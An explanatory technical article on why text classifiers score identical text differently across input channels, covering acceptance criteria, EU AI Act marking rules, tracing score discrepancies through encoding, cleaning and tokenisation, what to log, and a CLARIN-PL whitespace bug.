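- **Score drift below 0.02** for 95% of texts. This gives a warning about texts whose decisions haven't changed yet.

The percentages are examples. A filter that blocks payments needs stricter limits than one that sorts mail into folders, because its errors do more harm. With these invented results, the word-processor channel could pass, the PDF channel would fail because its FPR is too high, and the emails and scans would fail because their detection rates are too low.

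A single criterion can certify a useless model. Bayizere at first required only that the model find most of the critical messages. One configuration found 97.5% of them but recognised fewer than 1% of the urgent ones, because it labelled nearly all urgent messages critical. One of the conditions he added is a macro-F1 above 2/3. If a model abandons one of three classes, that class has an F1 of 0, so even perfect results on the other two give an average of

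(1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3

The condition guarantees little beyond that. With a macro-F1 of 0.70, the weakest class could still have an F1 of 0.10. Bayizere also marks which of his limits he derived and which he inherited without a source, such as the requirement to find 95% of critical messages. An operator could do the same, so that whoever revises the criteria knows which numbers were chosen for a reason.

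The operator needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the parser, OCR engine, cleaning rules, tokeniser, model or serving hardware. After a parser change, an operator that has kept the original files can extract them all again and rescore only the texts whose cleaned strings changed. A new tokeniser or model requires a full run and new thresholds, because every score may have changed.

Channels also change without the operator doing anything, as when some chat models began writing U+202F in place of ordinary spaces. A weekly count of unusual code points in each channel would reveal such changes. If the share of texts with U+202F rises from 0.1% to 3%, the operator can run a sample through the test before users complain.

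Bayizere proposes a further safeguard for live use. The service would score each message twice, once as received and once with its capitals and punctuation removed, and send it to a person if the two answers differed. He has not built or measured this. It would roughly double the computing time, and it would not catch messages for which the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

### What the EU rules require

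Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known official rule on robustness in this area, but it covers the marking of AI-generated content, not the classifiers that judge it. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The article gives no figure for robustness, but requires providers' technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art.

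Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* for the European Commission's AI Office. It separates three activities that are easy to confuse.

Marking means adding a signal to the content. Files can carry signed metadata as well as a watermark, but plain text can't carry metadata, so the code allows a watermark alone. Very short texts are exempt, but texts of more than 200 tokens need the watermark, even though it may be less reliable than in very long ones.

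**Detecting the mark** means finding that signal again. Each provider must offer a free way to check for its own marks. For plain text, the provider may limit access to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading.

**Forensic detection** means recognising a provider's output after the mark is gone. It is the closest of the three to an AI-text detector. Bontcheva and colleagues make it optional because they didn't consider the methods mature enough to meet Article 50(2)'s requirements.

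Copying and exporting matter most for the first two. An earlier draft of the code, quoted by PYMNTS, described a watermark that "withstands typical processing steps". The corresponding sentence in the final version requires only that the watermark be difficult to separate from the content, and another measure covers robustness. There are no recognised benchmarks yet, so providers may show compliance through documented internal tests, which the authorities can review. Copying text into and back out of a word processor, a PDF and an email would be an obvious test to include. A program that looks for a watermark in word choices usually has to split the text into tokens first, so changed characters could affect its result too.

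The EU AI Act's marking rules now apply to both old and new systems. The European Commission published its code of practice on 10 June 2026, and the duties began on 2 August, according to its question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) says that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the act. The maximum fine for missing marks is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

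Signing the code helps a provider, and the Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July. However, Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that chooses another route must show that its method meets Article 50, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

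Article 50(2) therefore doesn't require a moderation filter, or a university's AI-text detector, to give the same text the same score whether it is typed or pasted. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, including against errors in the environment where they operate. That could cover a classifier that filters job applications. William Fry reports that the obligations for high-risk systems of this kind now start on 2 December 2027.

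### Tracing a discrepancy

Suppose a customer's complaint scores 0.49 when typed into a web form and 0.51 when pasted from a chat window. The operator first rescores each stored text twice, by itself and with fixed settings. If the difference persists, it comes from the text or from how the software processes it. If it disappears, the likely cause is the batch, padding or number format used in the original scoring.

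The operator then compares the two versions stage by stage to find where they first differ and where cleaning should have removed the difference but didn't.

| Stage | What to compare | Likely cause of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | the stored files or messages | another encoding or program, which may be harmless |
| Code points after decoding | the list of U+ numbers, not the text on the screen | curly apostrophes, unusual spaces, text read in the wrong encoding |
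| Code points after cleaning | the same list again | a missing cleaning rule, or rules in the wrong order |
| Tokens | the token numbers and the number of tokens cut off | tokeniser rules, a length limit, missing tokeniser files |
| Padding and positions | the width of the batch and the number of the first real token | left padding with positions by column |
| Logits and score | the unrounded values | number format, quantisation, hardware or model version |
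| Decision | the threshold | separate thresholds per channel, or an old configuration |

In the example, the pasted text has a narrow no-break space (U+202F) between "first" and "refund". Its bytes are E2 80 AF instead of 20, and the decoded code points differ as well. If the cleaning step replaces U+202F with an ordinary space, the strings are identical after that step, and the operator has to look for the cause further down the table. If the code points still differ after cleaning, the first thing to check for is a missing cleaning rule.

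A difference in bytes alone is often harmless. For example, Windows-1252 and UTF-8 files store é differently, but both give the same code point if the software decodes them correctly. Very small differences in the logits are usually harmless too. When Kasa and colleagues moved a text to another position in the same batch on a GPU, the logits changed by about 0.00001 and no label changed.

Two versions of a long document can differ in many places, and the first difference may not be the one that changes the score. The operator can replace half of the differing passages with the typed version's and score the text again. If the score returns to the typed value, the cause is in that half. With 16 differences and a single cause, four rounds of halving are enough to find it. If neither half restores the score, several artefacts are probably contributing, and the operator has to undo them one at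 a time and record how far each moves the score.

Someone who uses a classifier through another company's API can't inspect its tokens or padding. They can send the typed version 20 times to see how much the score varies for identical text, and then send versions that differ from it by one character. If changing a character shifts the score by more than the normal variation every time, that character is probably the cause.

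### What to log

Tracing a discrepancy depends on records from the time of the original decision. Kasa and colleagues distinguish settings that an operator fixes for a whole deployment from conditions that vary with each request, and a log can use the same division.

| Once per release | For every request |
|---|---|
| versions of the parsers, OCR engine and cleaning rules | channel |
| checksum of the model and tokeniser files, vocabulary size | hash of the raw input, the cleaned text and the token sequence |
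| hardware, software and number format | number of tokens, number cut off, share of unknown tokens |
| quantisation method and scale | batch size and padded width |
| padding side and rule for numbering positions | logits and score, unrounded |
| threshold for each channel | decision |

A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and with a good method two different texts practically never share one. Comparing the hashes of two requests at each stage shows where they started to differ, without the operator having to store what the users wrote. Finding the character responsible requires the original texts. A keyed hash is safer for short messages, because anyone can calculate the ordinary hash of a likely sentence and look for it in the log.

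Storage may also be restricted by law or agreement. Under the EU code, for instance, a provider that checks texts for its own watermark is not allowed to keep copies of them. The user can ask for a signed result that contains the time and a hash of the submitted content. If two texts look the same, comparing their hashes would show whether the service received the same content.

Logs should include the logits because scores can change without changing the labels. For the classifiers that calculate the probability of the whole text, Kasa and colleagues compared moving to a quantised CPU version with serving in large mixed batches. Both changed the same share of labels, but the mixed batches moved the raw scores several times as far on average. An operator who recorded only labels would have considered the two changes equally disruptive.

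Recording a value is also useless if nobody reads it. Bayizere counted thirteen times the project had stored an important fact correctly and overlooked it. For example, the project had a file from the beginning showing that every row in one test set used a phrase that also appeared in the training data. Automatic alarms help with values that should never change unnoticed, such as the vocabulary size, and values that should stay low, such as the share of unknown tokens.

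### A case from CLARIN-PL

CLARIN-PL's *Fix non-space whitespace characters destroying predictions* documents a bug of this kind in the code of a Polish language-technology project. A cleaning function was meant to make each text match the format of the training data, which was in lower case and had no punctuation or double spaces, before the model received it. The function deleted everything except letters, digits and whitespace, removed repeated spaces and converted the rest to lower case.

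The filter accepted any whitespace, so tabs, line breaks and no-break spaces evidently reached the model, which expected only plain spaces. The typed sample sentence became "the cafés first refund wasnt paid". The version with U+202F looked the same on screen after cleaning but had a different character after "first". An operator following the table above would have found that the two strings still differed and known to look for a missing rule.

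The fix is a function that replaces each whitespace character with a plain space. It must run before the step that removes repeated spaces, because replacing a line break that follows a space produces two spaces, which that step reduces to one. According to the title, the characters were "destroying predictions", but the change includes no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The corrected function still treats some equivalent texts differently. Its filter keeps é but deletes the separate combining accent U+0301, because Python doesn't count that accent as a letter. As a result, "café's" becomes "cafés" or "cafes", depending on whether its é is a single character or an e followed by the accent. The same can happen to Polish letters such as ó and ę if they arrive in decomposed form. An invariance test with both forms would reveal this, and applying NFC before the filter would correct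 it.
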